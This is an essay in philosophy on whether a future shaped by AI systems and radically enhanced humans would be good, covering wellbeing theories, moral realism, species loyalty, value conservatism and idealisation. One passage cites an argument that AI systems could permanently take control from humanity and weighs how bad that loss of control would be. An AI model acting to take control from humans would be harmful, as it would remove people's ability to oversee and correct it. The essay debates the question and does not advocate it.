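# Would a Future Shaped by AI and Enhanced Humans Be Good by Human Standards?

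## What it means to ask whether such a future is good

AI systems and technologically enhanced humans may one day share the world with ordinary people or replace them. Whether such a future would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen or how dangerous the transition would be. It is also harder to formulate, because those who live in that future may not value what people value today. Answering it requires ethics, the theory of wellbeing, and metaethics, which is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

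The members of one possible society, some centuries from now, are people who live for hundreds of years, with minds much sharper than anyone's today, and AI systems that work and govern alongside them. Nobody is poor or afraid. They say they are content with their lives, and they mean it. They also no longer care about family, privacy or art. Children grow up without particular parents, anyone may look into anyone else's thoughts, and nobody has composed music in a century because nobody has wanted to.

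Many people alive today would recoil from parts of such a future, while the members of that society would find this reaction quaint, so it is unclear who is entitled to say whether their world is good. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter ran into the same difficulty in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) when he asked which futures "we" should want. He wondered whether "we" meant all humans, or whichever species or government was dominant at the time. He left the matter there, remarking that what is desirable is "necessarily subjective", which many philosophers would dispute.

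### Enhanced humans, posthumans and value trajectories

In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2021) uses "enhancement" for technological interventions that increase capacities not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired. A drug that gives a healthy person perfect recall is therefore enhancement, while one that restores a failing memory is therapy. The distinction is least clear for ageing, which some biologists now regard as a disease. Blackford follows the usual practice of counting a greatly extended lifespan as enhancement.

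He also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement raises a person's capacities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. Radical enhancement goes far beyond those levels, which Agar illustrates with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. The people in the imagined society are well beyond all three. They are enhanced humans in the strong sense, meaning that technology has raised their capacities beyond the normal human range, though each keeps some continuity with the person he or she used to be.

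They are also posthumans as Nick Bostrom (2008) defines the term in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. By his definition, a posthuman has at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could attain without new technology. The capacities he lists are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. A healthy 300-year-old woman with ordinary intelligence and tastes would qualify on healthspan alone.

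The definition leaves out what a posthuman cares about. Bostrom, who argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people, gives the example of a posthuman who has just turned 170. This person has invented new art forms, hears music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, and is always ready to feel with those who suffer. The members of the imagined society could have the same capacities but no art. Bostrom also grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

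It is not settled which of these beings would count as human. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the case of people who replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. Reasonable people could disagree about whether humanity would be extinct if the emulations outlived the last biological human, and the answer affects whether "good for humans" still applies to that future.

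Values can change as well as capacities. A value trajectory is the path that the values of a person, a population or an AI system take over time. The idea comes from John Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, which describes civilisations as moving through a vast space of possible value systems. In his account, a value system specifies which things are good or bad, which beings count morally, how all of these rank against each other, and what attitude to take towards them (whether to maximise a good, say, or to protect it). It can change when people add or remove goods, widen or narrow the range of beings who count, or change the ranking.

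The imagined society has probably done all of this. It no longer values art or privacy, and it now includes AI systems among those who matter morally. It is less clear whether family means nothing to anyone, or whether people still value it but always put something else first. A critic today might feel quite differently about those two cases.

Danaher also separates predicting how values will change from judging whether they should. He builds on the work of the historian Ian Morris, who traces many past changes in values to the way societies captured energy. Farming societies, for instance, prized female sexual purity partly because they passed land down through family lines. Such an explanation can be correct without settling whether people were right to hold the value. Similarly, someone could explain fully how the future society lost its interest in art and still not know whether the loss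 was bad.

### What people want and what is worth wanting

The society's members have what they want, which is the most obvious point in its favour, but what people desire is not always desirable, in the sense of being worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry collects cases in which the two differ. One, from Derek Parfit, is a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and quite severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. The supply is free and endless. A person who took it up would satisfy one more strong desire each day, but it is hard to see any reason to start. In another case, an orphan raised in a monastery may stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, though his life might well have gone better if he had become a cook.

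How far the future society resembles the monk depends on what its members know. If they have studied family life and concert halls and have no interest in them, their choice carries more weight than if the records were lost long ago.

G.E. Moore made the best-known argument for the distinction in 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) entry, Moore took any proposed definition of "good" in natural terms, such as "pleasant" or "satisfies a desire we desire to have", and asked whether a thing that fits the definition is really good. If the definition were correct, the question would be as silly as asking whether a triangle has three sides. Because the question is never silly, Moore concluded that goodness cannot be the same as any natural property.

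Later philosophers found a gap in Moore's argument. People who understood the word "water" could once wonder whether water was H2O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some kind of satisfied desire, even though nobody can tell this from the words alone. So the argument does not prove that the contented society falls short of being good, but anyone who infers "it is good" directly from "they want it" still has to justify that inference.

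*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that developers can align an AI system only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. If those beliefs are mistaken, even a perfectly aligned system will act on them.

### Good for someone and good overall

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Bostrom's case for posthuman lives is about how good they are for those who live them. He sets aside overall evaluations, which might also depend on diversity, equality or fairness, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still think a world of such lives worse than this one.

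Welfarists hold that only wellbeing ultimately matters, so they count the end of art as a loss only if it makes somebody's life go worse. Other philosophers think a world can be worse without being worse for anyone. Moore went further and denied that "good for me" means anything beyond "good". Richard Kraut has suggested nearly the opposite, that we should avoid plain "good" where possible and speak only of what is good for someone and of reasons for action.

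Even a welfarist needs an account of what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so an hour of bliss in a convincing simulation is worth as much as an equally blissful hour in the real world. Preference-satisfaction (or desire) theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, so a woman who wants to write a great novel gains nothing from merely believing that she has. Objective-list theorists hold that some things improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them, so friendship, for example, would be good even for a contented hermit.

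A hedonist would probably say the imagined society is doing very well, and so would a preference theorist. An objective-list theorist's answer depends on what is on the list. If it includes family love and the appreciation of beauty, these people are missing something important, and their contentment means only that they do not feel the lack.

A hybrid view holds that the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. On this view, giving the society back its museums would not benefit its members, because they would not care about them. They would still be worse off than otherwise similar people who had kept the taste for art, so any harm came from losing that taste.

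Enhancement raises a particular problem for objective lists. In one influential version, perfectionism, things belong on the list because they perfect human nature. If people have fundamentally changed their nature, it is unclear whether the old list or a new one applies to them, and AI systems never had a human nature to perfect. Most philosophers of wellbeing assume that a single theory fits every being whose life can go well or badly, but a minority hold that humans and non-humans need different theories.

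*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) gives a rough idea of professional opinion. Of the philosophers who answered its 2020 question on wellbeing, 53.2% accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 18.6% desire satisfaction and 12.7% hedonism. Asked whether they would enter an "experience machine" that would give them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, 76.9% said no. Many take that reaction to refute hedonism, but according to the Stanford entry this dismisses the theory too quickly, because hedonists can reply that the intuition is a product of common sense and may be mistaken.

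### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Hutter takes a side in the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists when he says that the desirable is subjective. Realists, in the sense relevant here, hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry divides them into three camps. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth, so "that future is bad" is more like a groan than a report. Error theorists think that such judgements aim at truth but always fail, as an atheist thinks claims about God's will do. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on us. The entry illustrates this dependence with a diamond, which would consist of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise but is worth $1,000 only because of what people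 think it is worth.

For a realist, whether a world without art would be bad doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so every member of the future society could be wrong about it, and so could everyone alive now. A non-objectivist thinks the answer depends on how people value such a world, so it matters a great deal whose valuation counts.

In the same survey, 62.1% of respondents favoured realism and 26.1% anti-realism. The figures come from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those Bourget and Chalmers invited, and the two do not claim that such a majority is evidence of truth. Even if realism is true, that alone would settle little. If moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, everyone can be mistaken about them, and realism does not guarantee that we can discover them. Anti-realists can still judge the future. Blackford doubts that any values have objective authority over us, and he concludes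 that people have little choice but to judge radical enhancement by the values they have.

### Four readings of "in a human sense"

Someone who asks whether the future will be good "in a human sense" could have any of four standards in mind:

- By the values people hold now, a future is good if it contains what people alive today care about and keeps out what they abhor.
- By what people would endorse after good reflection, a future is good if today's people would approve of it once they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly.
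- By the approval of those who will live then, a future is good if its own inhabitants, judging by their own values, are glad of it.
- By an impartial measure that also covers humans, a future is good if it does well on a scale that favours no species and no era, with human lives counted alongside all others.

The imagined society passes the test of its inhabitants' approval, because they are described as content. By present values, it does badly on family, privacy and art, but well on long life and freedom from want, which people today also prize. The other two standards are harder to apply. After reflection, people might miss art more than they expected, or wonder why they had valued privacy so much. An impartial measure needs a theory of what to measure, and hedonists and their rivals disagree about that.

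Realists may find the impartial standard natural, but anti-realists can also adopt an impartial standard simply because they care about all sentient beings alike. A realist may also doubt that anyone can directly judge what is impartially good, and so rely on careful human reflection as the best available guide.

### Agreement is not the same as goodness

Writers on the long-term future can easily confuse three questions: whether the values of AIs and enhanced humans will come to agree with each other, whether they will agree with ours, and whether the result will be good. In the imagined society, the AIs and enhanced humans agree almost completely with each other but not with us. We cannot judge from either fact whether their world is good unless we have already chosen a standard that makes agreement decisive.

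Enhanced humans and AIs might also never converge in their values and still live well under rules that let each pursue its own ends. Or AIs might reject our aims and produce something worthwhile anyway. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out the case that AI systems could permanently take control from humanity, allows for this. According to the paper, anyone optimistic about the future such systems would try to create should think that losing human control would do much less damage to the future. Few people concerned with AI risk are that optimistic, but their view depends on what they expect the systems to do with the world, and they can't infer that just from the systems' disagreement with us.

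A future that matches our values could also be bad. Danaher notes that for a very long time, most societies held that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men. If one of those societies had built machines that shared its values exactly, it would still have had slavery. Our present values may contain equally serious errors.

Even people alive now don share one set of standards that we could call "ours". *ARCHES* describes individual preferences as "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement". A monk, a libertarian and a mother of six would miss different things in the imagined society, and some people today would choose to live there.

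## Judging by the values people hold now

People alive today disagree about many things, but most love their children, feel some sympathy for strangers in pain and want their own society to survive. The first of the four standards is whether a future keeps concerns like these and the things people value because of them. Under the strict form of this standard, a future is good only if it does.

One argument for this standard is that people deciding today whether to allow radical enhancement, or to build AI systems that will outlast them, have only their own values to consult. Deferring to their descendants' values gives them little guidance, because the descendants may be equally pleased with themselves whichever choice is made. Another option is to appeal to something grander than human values. The writer Ted Chu, for example, wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" and thinks that peace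 and happiness matter only as far as they serve the evolution of the universe. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it serves nothing they already care about, and he finds no convincing answer in Chu's book.

### Values that belong to a species

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar uses this idea to argue against radical enhancement. He defends what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value an experience or way of living that has no value for members of another. He does not extend this to cultures, so he applies the same standard to all humans.

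In a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he contrasts two ways of assessing an enhancement. Under the "objective ideal", its value depends on how much it raises a capacity, so more memory or more years of life always count as a gain. Under the "anthropocentric ideal", its value depends on human standards. Suppose an enhancement let a listener grasp every harmonic relation in a string quartet at first hearing. It would score well on the objective ideal, but if she then found all quartets as dull as noughts and crosses, she would have lost something that humans rightly value.

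Agar expects losses of this kind to be widespread. According to Bronstein's (2010) review of *Humanity's End*, Agar admires how people respond to adversity, their stable identities and interests as adults, and their long relationships. He doubts that beings who live forever, keep expanding their intelligence and face no hardship would share many of these traits. Bostrom has suggested that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Agar sees no basis for this, and Bronstein agrees, remarking that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, though chimpanzees do.

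Agar grants that people also want longer lives and sharper minds, so enhancement serves some human values, but he worries that it will do so at the expense of other values. Someone who does not age has far more years to lose in a car crash than someone who does, so Agar predicts that ageless people would develop an extreme and restricting fear of death. He also fears that they would lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. Blackford replies that the prediction about fear is speculative, whereas ordinary ageing certainly does take away much of what people enjoy.

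Enhanced people might well be glad they changed, but Agar gives their approval little weight. He calls a change transformative when it alters people's characteristics so much that they have reason to value their experiences and achievements differently afterwards. A person could therefore make a decision that is poor by her own standards and later approve of it only because it changed her. This is a good reason not to treat later approval as proof that the change was good, but it does not show that her earlier judgment was right.

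Blackford's main objection is that "human values" may include too little to support Agar's argument. Human societies everywhere have valued their own security, love of kin and some empathy beyond the family, but past that minimum people differ, and some of their conflicts look permanent. A fuller list of shared values might favour enhancement, since people in many societies seem to resent the limits of human life. People can also want what humans typically want without wanting to stay human. Blackford thinks Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values he shares with his readers.

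### Taking the human side

Agar's critics can also ask why human standards should have any special authority. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, answers that no other standpoint is available unless we meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. The universe, he argues, has no point of view from which human life is either important or trivial. People can therefore give humans special consideration because humans matter more to us, without believing that humans matter more in some absolute sense.

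Peter Singer and others call this preference speciesism and compare it with racism. Williams thinks the comparison fails. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought that "he's black" was reason enough, and they added false claims about intelligence or character. But we do treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental powers.

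Singer would assess each individual for properties such as self-awareness and rationality rather than for species membership. Williams asks why those properties should be morally relevant if being human is not. If they matter because we esteem them, the same reason applies to being human, since we also care about human beings as such. Saying instead that a universe containing them is simply better appeals again to the cosmic point of view.

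Williams then imagines benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies, who have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble. They propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams argues that collaborators who accept whatever fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude may have no answer if the aliens conclude that the universe would be better without us. The only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

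The argument shows that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea. Williams does not claim that this loyalty always outweighs other considerations, and he acknowledges that appeals to group loyalty have often come with lies and violence. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau defends him against Julian Savulescu's charges that Williams underrates how much favoring one's own species resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Even if Grau is right, loyalty gives less guidance about enhanced humans than about aliens, because enhanced humans would be our descendants, or even our older selves. Both sides in a dispute over enhancement could claim to be standing up for human beings.

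### Keeping what is valuable

Someone with no loyalty to the human species could still object to replacing the things humans have made and loved. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could take their place. His grounds are that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, that we can value it because of its special relation to us, and that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

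Most of his argument concerns the first ground. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better statue by destroying a fine one. Cohen, in a passage that Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, says that someone who happily makes the exchange treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". The statue itself deserved care, not just the amount of beauty it contained.

The bias has limits. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, expresses them as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* has because it already exists. Replacement is justified only if

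*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If the old statue is worth 10 and the fact that it already exists adds 3, a new one worth 12 should not replace it, but one worth 14 should. Cohen's conservatism therefore supports the claim that losing what people now value is bad, though large enough gains can outweigh the loss. It can't support the stricter claim that a future is good only if it keeps those things.

Bader also points out that, awkwardly for Cohen's principle, the replacement acquires extra weight of its own once it exists. People should regret the prospect of the exchange, yet afterwards they may have no reason to regret or reverse it. If a future society replaced families with some other arrangement, the principle would soon protect the new arrangement.

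Nebel doubts that mere existence explains the bias, since nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He discusses Samuel Scheffler's alternative, in which our reason to preserve a thing depends on our valuing it. Valuing involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody is acquainted with a replacement that does not exist yet. This version applies to kinds of experience as well as to single objects. Nebel notes that losing the capacity for sexual pleasure would be regrettable in itself, even if people gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. Many radical enhancements could involve similar trades.

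Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also relies on attachment. He argues that a person who is always ready to trade up, even to a new spouse with slightly better features, will probably live less happily than one who can be content. On his account, the reason to conserve a valued thing fades after it is gone. That fits the imagined society rather well. People who love music now have a strong reason to stop it from dying out, but little of that reason may be left a century after the last composer, when nobody misses music.

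Some philosophers think these cases need no special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of them by counting historical significance as valuable in its own right. An old cathedral is then preferable to a prettier new one because its history makes it worth more. On either view, a future that discards everything old loses something of value.

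### What people say they want

In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people in four studies whether they would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

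Agar would expect people to guard their identities in this way. However, their reluctance depended on wording. When an advertising line presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose and the preference for changing only the less fundamental traits disappeared. People may care about staying themselves without having a firm view of which changes would threaten that. A standard based on present attitudes has the same uncertainty, which marketers could exploit.

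In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people how bad human extinction would be. The participants were members of the British public, members of the American public and British students. They thought humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity and allows it to recover, even though only extinction removes all later generations. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species instead of humans, or when human extinction meant giving up a utopian future.

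People put more weight on humanity's survival when the future looks very good, which suggests that they want improvement as well as continuity. Neither study asked how participants would feel about AI systems as humanity's successors, and people who want a utopia for humans may not want one that has no humans in it.

### Earlier generations and their errors

If the strict standard is correct, it should also have been correct in the past. But by that standard, the slaveholding societies Danaher describes would have had to count abolition as a loss. Blackford similarly argues that if people in the past had foreseen how values would change, they might have blocked changes that many of us now welcome, including the loosening of sexual taboos and the loss of respect for many old reasons for going to war.

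A defender can reply that "the values people held" included those of the enslaved, who did not want slavery to continue. The standard looks so bad in this case partly because the objection is based only on the owners' values. This reply helps less with victims who cannot speak for themselves, such as animals, whose treatment future people may judge monstrous. Williams notes that other animals will never argue their own case, as oppressed human groups eventually do.

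Another reply is that the standard could disregard values that depend on false beliefs and keep the rest. Slave owners, for example, defended slavery with false claims about the people they enslaved, and those claims served to protect the system. Disregarding such values is sensible, but it starts to replace the standard with a different one, based on what people would value if they knew better rather than what they value now.

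Blackford answers that a change in values can be acceptable by people's present values, which already include some openness to change. Children want to grow up although they sense that adults have other priorities, and people become parents or doctors knowing that it will alter what they care about. Liberal societies also often welcome revolutions in values. This answer is harder to apply to radical enhancement, because the first person to undergo it will have no earlier examples to look at, unlike a medical student, who can look at doctors. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and taking stock after each.

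### The reversal test

People may also favour present human life only because they are used to it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect this status quo bias. When someone says that raising some quantity, such as lifespan or intelligence, would make things worse, we ask whether lowering it would make things better. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best available, and they should explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

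Bostrom and Ord allow for several good explanations. Evolution may already have found the best balance, the change may be costly or risky, or it may harm people who already exist. But the evolutionary explanation is weak for ageing. Blackford explains that natural selection has little effect on what happens to organisms after they reproduce, so most scientific accounts treat bodily decline as a side effect of evolution rather than an adaptation.

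They add a second version to address worries about transition. In it, a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would want the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to wear off, which would leave everyone cleverer than before. If nobody would then want to damage their own brain to stay at the old level, it is hard to see why that level deserved protection.

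Agar responds, as Bronstein reports, that it is intellectually lazy to accuse people of status quo bias for pointing out possible problems. That is fair when the critic has a specific problem in mind, because the test accepts specific explanations. Cohen can go further and say some bias towards existing things is rational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a way to avoid the charge of bias altogether, by arguing that certain properties of a thing directly warrant keeping it, so the reason for keeping it doesn't depend on familiarity.

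These replies work better for some values than for others. Few people are attached to an average lifespan of about 80 in the way they are attached to a cathedral or a marriage, so the test is quite effective against someone who defends present levels of health, memory or intelligence. It is much less effective against someone who wants to keep a particular friendship or musical tradition, because changing it in either direction could destroy what they love.

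A related challenge appears in the comments on *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a forum post whose author values other minds only as far as they resemble human ones. A commenter asks us to imagine that humans had never had love, friendship or humour, and that somebody then invented one of them. Many people would see no value in it, and the commenter thinks they would be mistaken. The author replies that nobody could show them to be objectively wrong, and that a world where humour had no value seems acceptable. The reply is consistent, but it implies that beings with a form of joy unknown to us would be missing nothing by our standard if they lost it, however much it meant to them.

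### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a problem about the limits of our present concepts. Through a series of invented memoirs, he imagines that ants could make humans do what ants want, as ants understand it. The ants stand for us and the humans for a superintelligent AI.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease sweeps through the colonies. In later memoirs, the humans have science but face limits on how they may use it. In one, they may act only in ways that ants could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot make an antifungal drug. In another, they may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted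 to protecting ants, while the ants remain on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer suspects that the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if their hills had to be slightly different.

Present values are a limited standard because people can't ask for what they can't conceive of. If they let powerful AI systems preserve only what they now recognise as valuable, they may be rejecting something as beneficial as medicine.

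The analogy is open to challenge because humans have general concepts such as illness, cure and discovery, so they can endorse a treatment without understanding its chemistry. Conitzer considers whether future AI might surpass humans but remain comprehensible to them, so that people could still give useful input with enough effort and help. He doubts this but hasn't shown it to be false. He also sets aside human enhancement, which might let people understand the new options but, by Agar's argument, might also change what they want. And some people may be content with the sacred ant hill, since a protected human world that misses most of what the universe offers would still be far better than many alternatives.

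### What makes a value human

Some present values therefore have a stronger claim to last than others. A preference that depends on a factual mistake has almost no claim, and a preference for today's level of some capacity has little once the practical risks are under control. Attachments to particular people, works and practices have a stronger claim, though a much better alternative could still outweigh it. Concerns found in nearly every society, such as love for one's children and empathy with others, probably have the strongest. Blackford, who thinks nobody is obliged to "remain human", still insists that enhancement should not weaken people's empathy and social bonds.

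The word "human" can refer to a biological species, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* entry notes that it can also carry an ethical meaning. Agar uses the biological sense, in which a species is a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. He thinks radical enhancement may create barriers to reproduction and so produce beings who are no longer human. Blackford answers that the barriers would be mostly psychological. Ageless people might marry among themselves, much as rich people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the same species as everyone else. Bronstein adds that this definition of a species may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish.

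Species membership is a poor guide to what would be lost. The members of the imagined society might be able to have children with people like us and yet care nothing for family or art, while someone genetically unable to have such children might still love her daughter and play the cello. A present way of life is too narrow a measure, because people live very differently and many would gladly give up parts of their own way of life, starting with disease and decline. A set of concerns is a better measure, because enhanced humans could keep it and AI systems might come to share it, while beings with fully human bodies could lose it.

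On this reading of the standard, some of the imagined society's losses matter more than others. The end of music is a serious loss to people who love it, although great gains elsewhere might make up for it. Losing privacy matters less than losing music or family if people mainly want privacy as protection against others who would harm them, since the society may have removed that danger. The end of parents' love for their own children is much harder to excuse, because that love is one of the few things almost everyone alive today would want the future to keep.

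## Judging by what people would endorse after reflection

Setting aside the slave owners' false beliefs means asking what they would have valued if they had known better. Under the second standard, we ask what everyone alive today would value if they knew better and had also thought clearly. Philosophers call imagining an improved judge in this way "idealisation".

The main attraction of this standard is that it lets people be wrong about value. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers a simple relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. Nobody's moral views could then be mistaken, so there would be no point in reflecting to improve them. Wellbeing raises a similar problem. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible.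 The marriage would not benefit her. Conversely, someone with no desire to taste pineapple might love it. If a person's good depends on her desires at all, it seems to depend on the desires she would have if she understood her options.

### Three improved judges

Philosophers have disagreed about who the improved judge is and what the judge should decide. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an "ideal observer" would approve of it. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has consistent views, has no personal stake in the matter, and has no passions that could distort her verdict. She is otherwise a normal human being. She judges right and wrong in general, so she cannot favour her own children over anyone else's, though she might well approve of parents who favour theirs.

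David Lewis proposed a dispositional theory of value in 1989, which defines value by how we would respond under certain conditions. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. The theory requires only a fairly modest improvement in us because, as Sobel notes, we would need accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. To find out whether a life without music would be good, we would have to imagine, accurately and in detail, living it. Lewis accepted that another population might respond differently.

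In Peter Railton's theory, the judge of what is good for a person is an adviser, who is an improved version of that same person. In his best-known example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie with full information and no errors of reasoning would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The verdict depends on what the adviser would want his ordinary self to want, not on what he wants for himself, since he isn't thirsty. Railton designed the theory this way because he thought that a person's good must have some appeal to that person, and that an account of it should not be "intolerably alienating".

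These differences affect how each theory applies to a strange future. Railton's adviser might tell a woman alive today that living for 300 years would be good for her. It would not follow that a world full of 300-year-olds would be good. That question is closer to what Firth's observer judges.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom uses a theory like Lewis's to argue that it could be very good for most people to become posthuman. He first points out that people fit air bags, see doctors and pay for medical research, which suggests that they want to stay alive and healthy. Their survey answers are less consistent. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching that age would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people took the first question as a chance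 to show that they had come to terms with death, so he trusts their choices more than their survey answers.

Bostrom then argues that people who have experienced a condition are better judges of it than people who have not. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Similarly, a clear-headed 90-year-old is a better judge of another year at 90 than she was at 20. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not shorten their lives at all in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve.

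Bostrom makes a similar argument about the mind. Musically gifted people seem at least as eager to become more musical as people with no ear for music. He expects this would be true even in solitary confinement, where talent brings neither money nor praise. If every gain within the present human range is worth having, even to those near the top, it would be odd if further gains became worthless exactly where that range ends. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and possibly biased, since some people may have become gifted because they badly wanted to be.

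Finally, to connect these judgements to value, Bostrom considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it given perfect rationality, perfect information and perfect acquaintance with it. The very old and the very gifted fall short on all three counts, so even on this theory their approval doesn't prove that something is valuable. Bostrom treats their approval as evidence, which a critic could overturn by, for instance, finding a mistake in how very old people think about another year of life.

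The theory also allows for values that nobody has experienced yet. A young child cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and Bostrom thinks people today may be equally unable to see the value of posthuman emotions. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge tells them about plains, forests and a sea, and it seems reasonable to suppose that such a large region contains something of great value.

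### Whether an unknown can be a reason

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Andrés Vaccari replies that people cannot endorse what they do not understand. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still decide to take it up because she knows that she likes flying and doesn't mind some risk. People have no such basis for endorsing values they cannot yet comprehend, and Vaccari concludes that an unknown cannot be a reason. He adds that a posthuman world would result from countless separate choices by people with different values, so nobody who endorses it now can know what they are endorsing.

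He also uses Agar's example of posthumans with a much keener sense of smell, who might come to enjoy the scent of dog excrement. If we would value that scent once we were fully acquainted with it, the dispositional theory seems to imply that it is already one of our values. No parent choosing enhancements for a child would accept that. The theory might also imply that some things people now treasure are not among their values. Vaccari also sees no reason why a larger range of experiences should be a better one. Gills or wings would take us outside the human range, but that alone does not make them worth having.

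Greater capacities may not make anyone's life better either. Vaccari borrows the case of Cynthia, an imaginary woman with exceptional empathy and emotional intelligence. She could have been a kind social worker, but uses her gifts to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees.

Vaccari's criticism works well against the valley analogy. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, so we should expect the unexplored region to contain terrible lives as well as very good ones. The analogy therefore gives the tribe a reason to explore the region, but not yet to move there. The criticism is weaker against Bostrom's claims about health and memory, because people understand well enough what another healthy decade would be like.

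We can also sometimes have reason to want something we don't understand. A child who cannot understand romantic love can still sensibly believe adults who say it is worth having. Bostrom can't rely on similar testimony, because there are no posthumans to ask. Even if there were, we would need to know whether they could judge reliably on our behalf.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used idealisation to decide which goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI, if they could reliably give it any goal. He distrusted short lists of moral principles because the programmers might pick the wrong ones and would certainly leave out much of what people care about. He suggested that the AI should predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that, without counting any preferences of its own.

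Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but there is a plain sense in which he wants B. Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To extrapolate it, the AI would build a model of Fred and ask what he would want if several things were different:

- He would know more, including which box holds the diamond.
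- He would think faster and better, so that he saw at once a solution that would otherwise take him a week.
- He would be more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
- He would have matured alongside other people, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

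Fred also has a say in the method, since the AI should count only those desires that he would want it to count.

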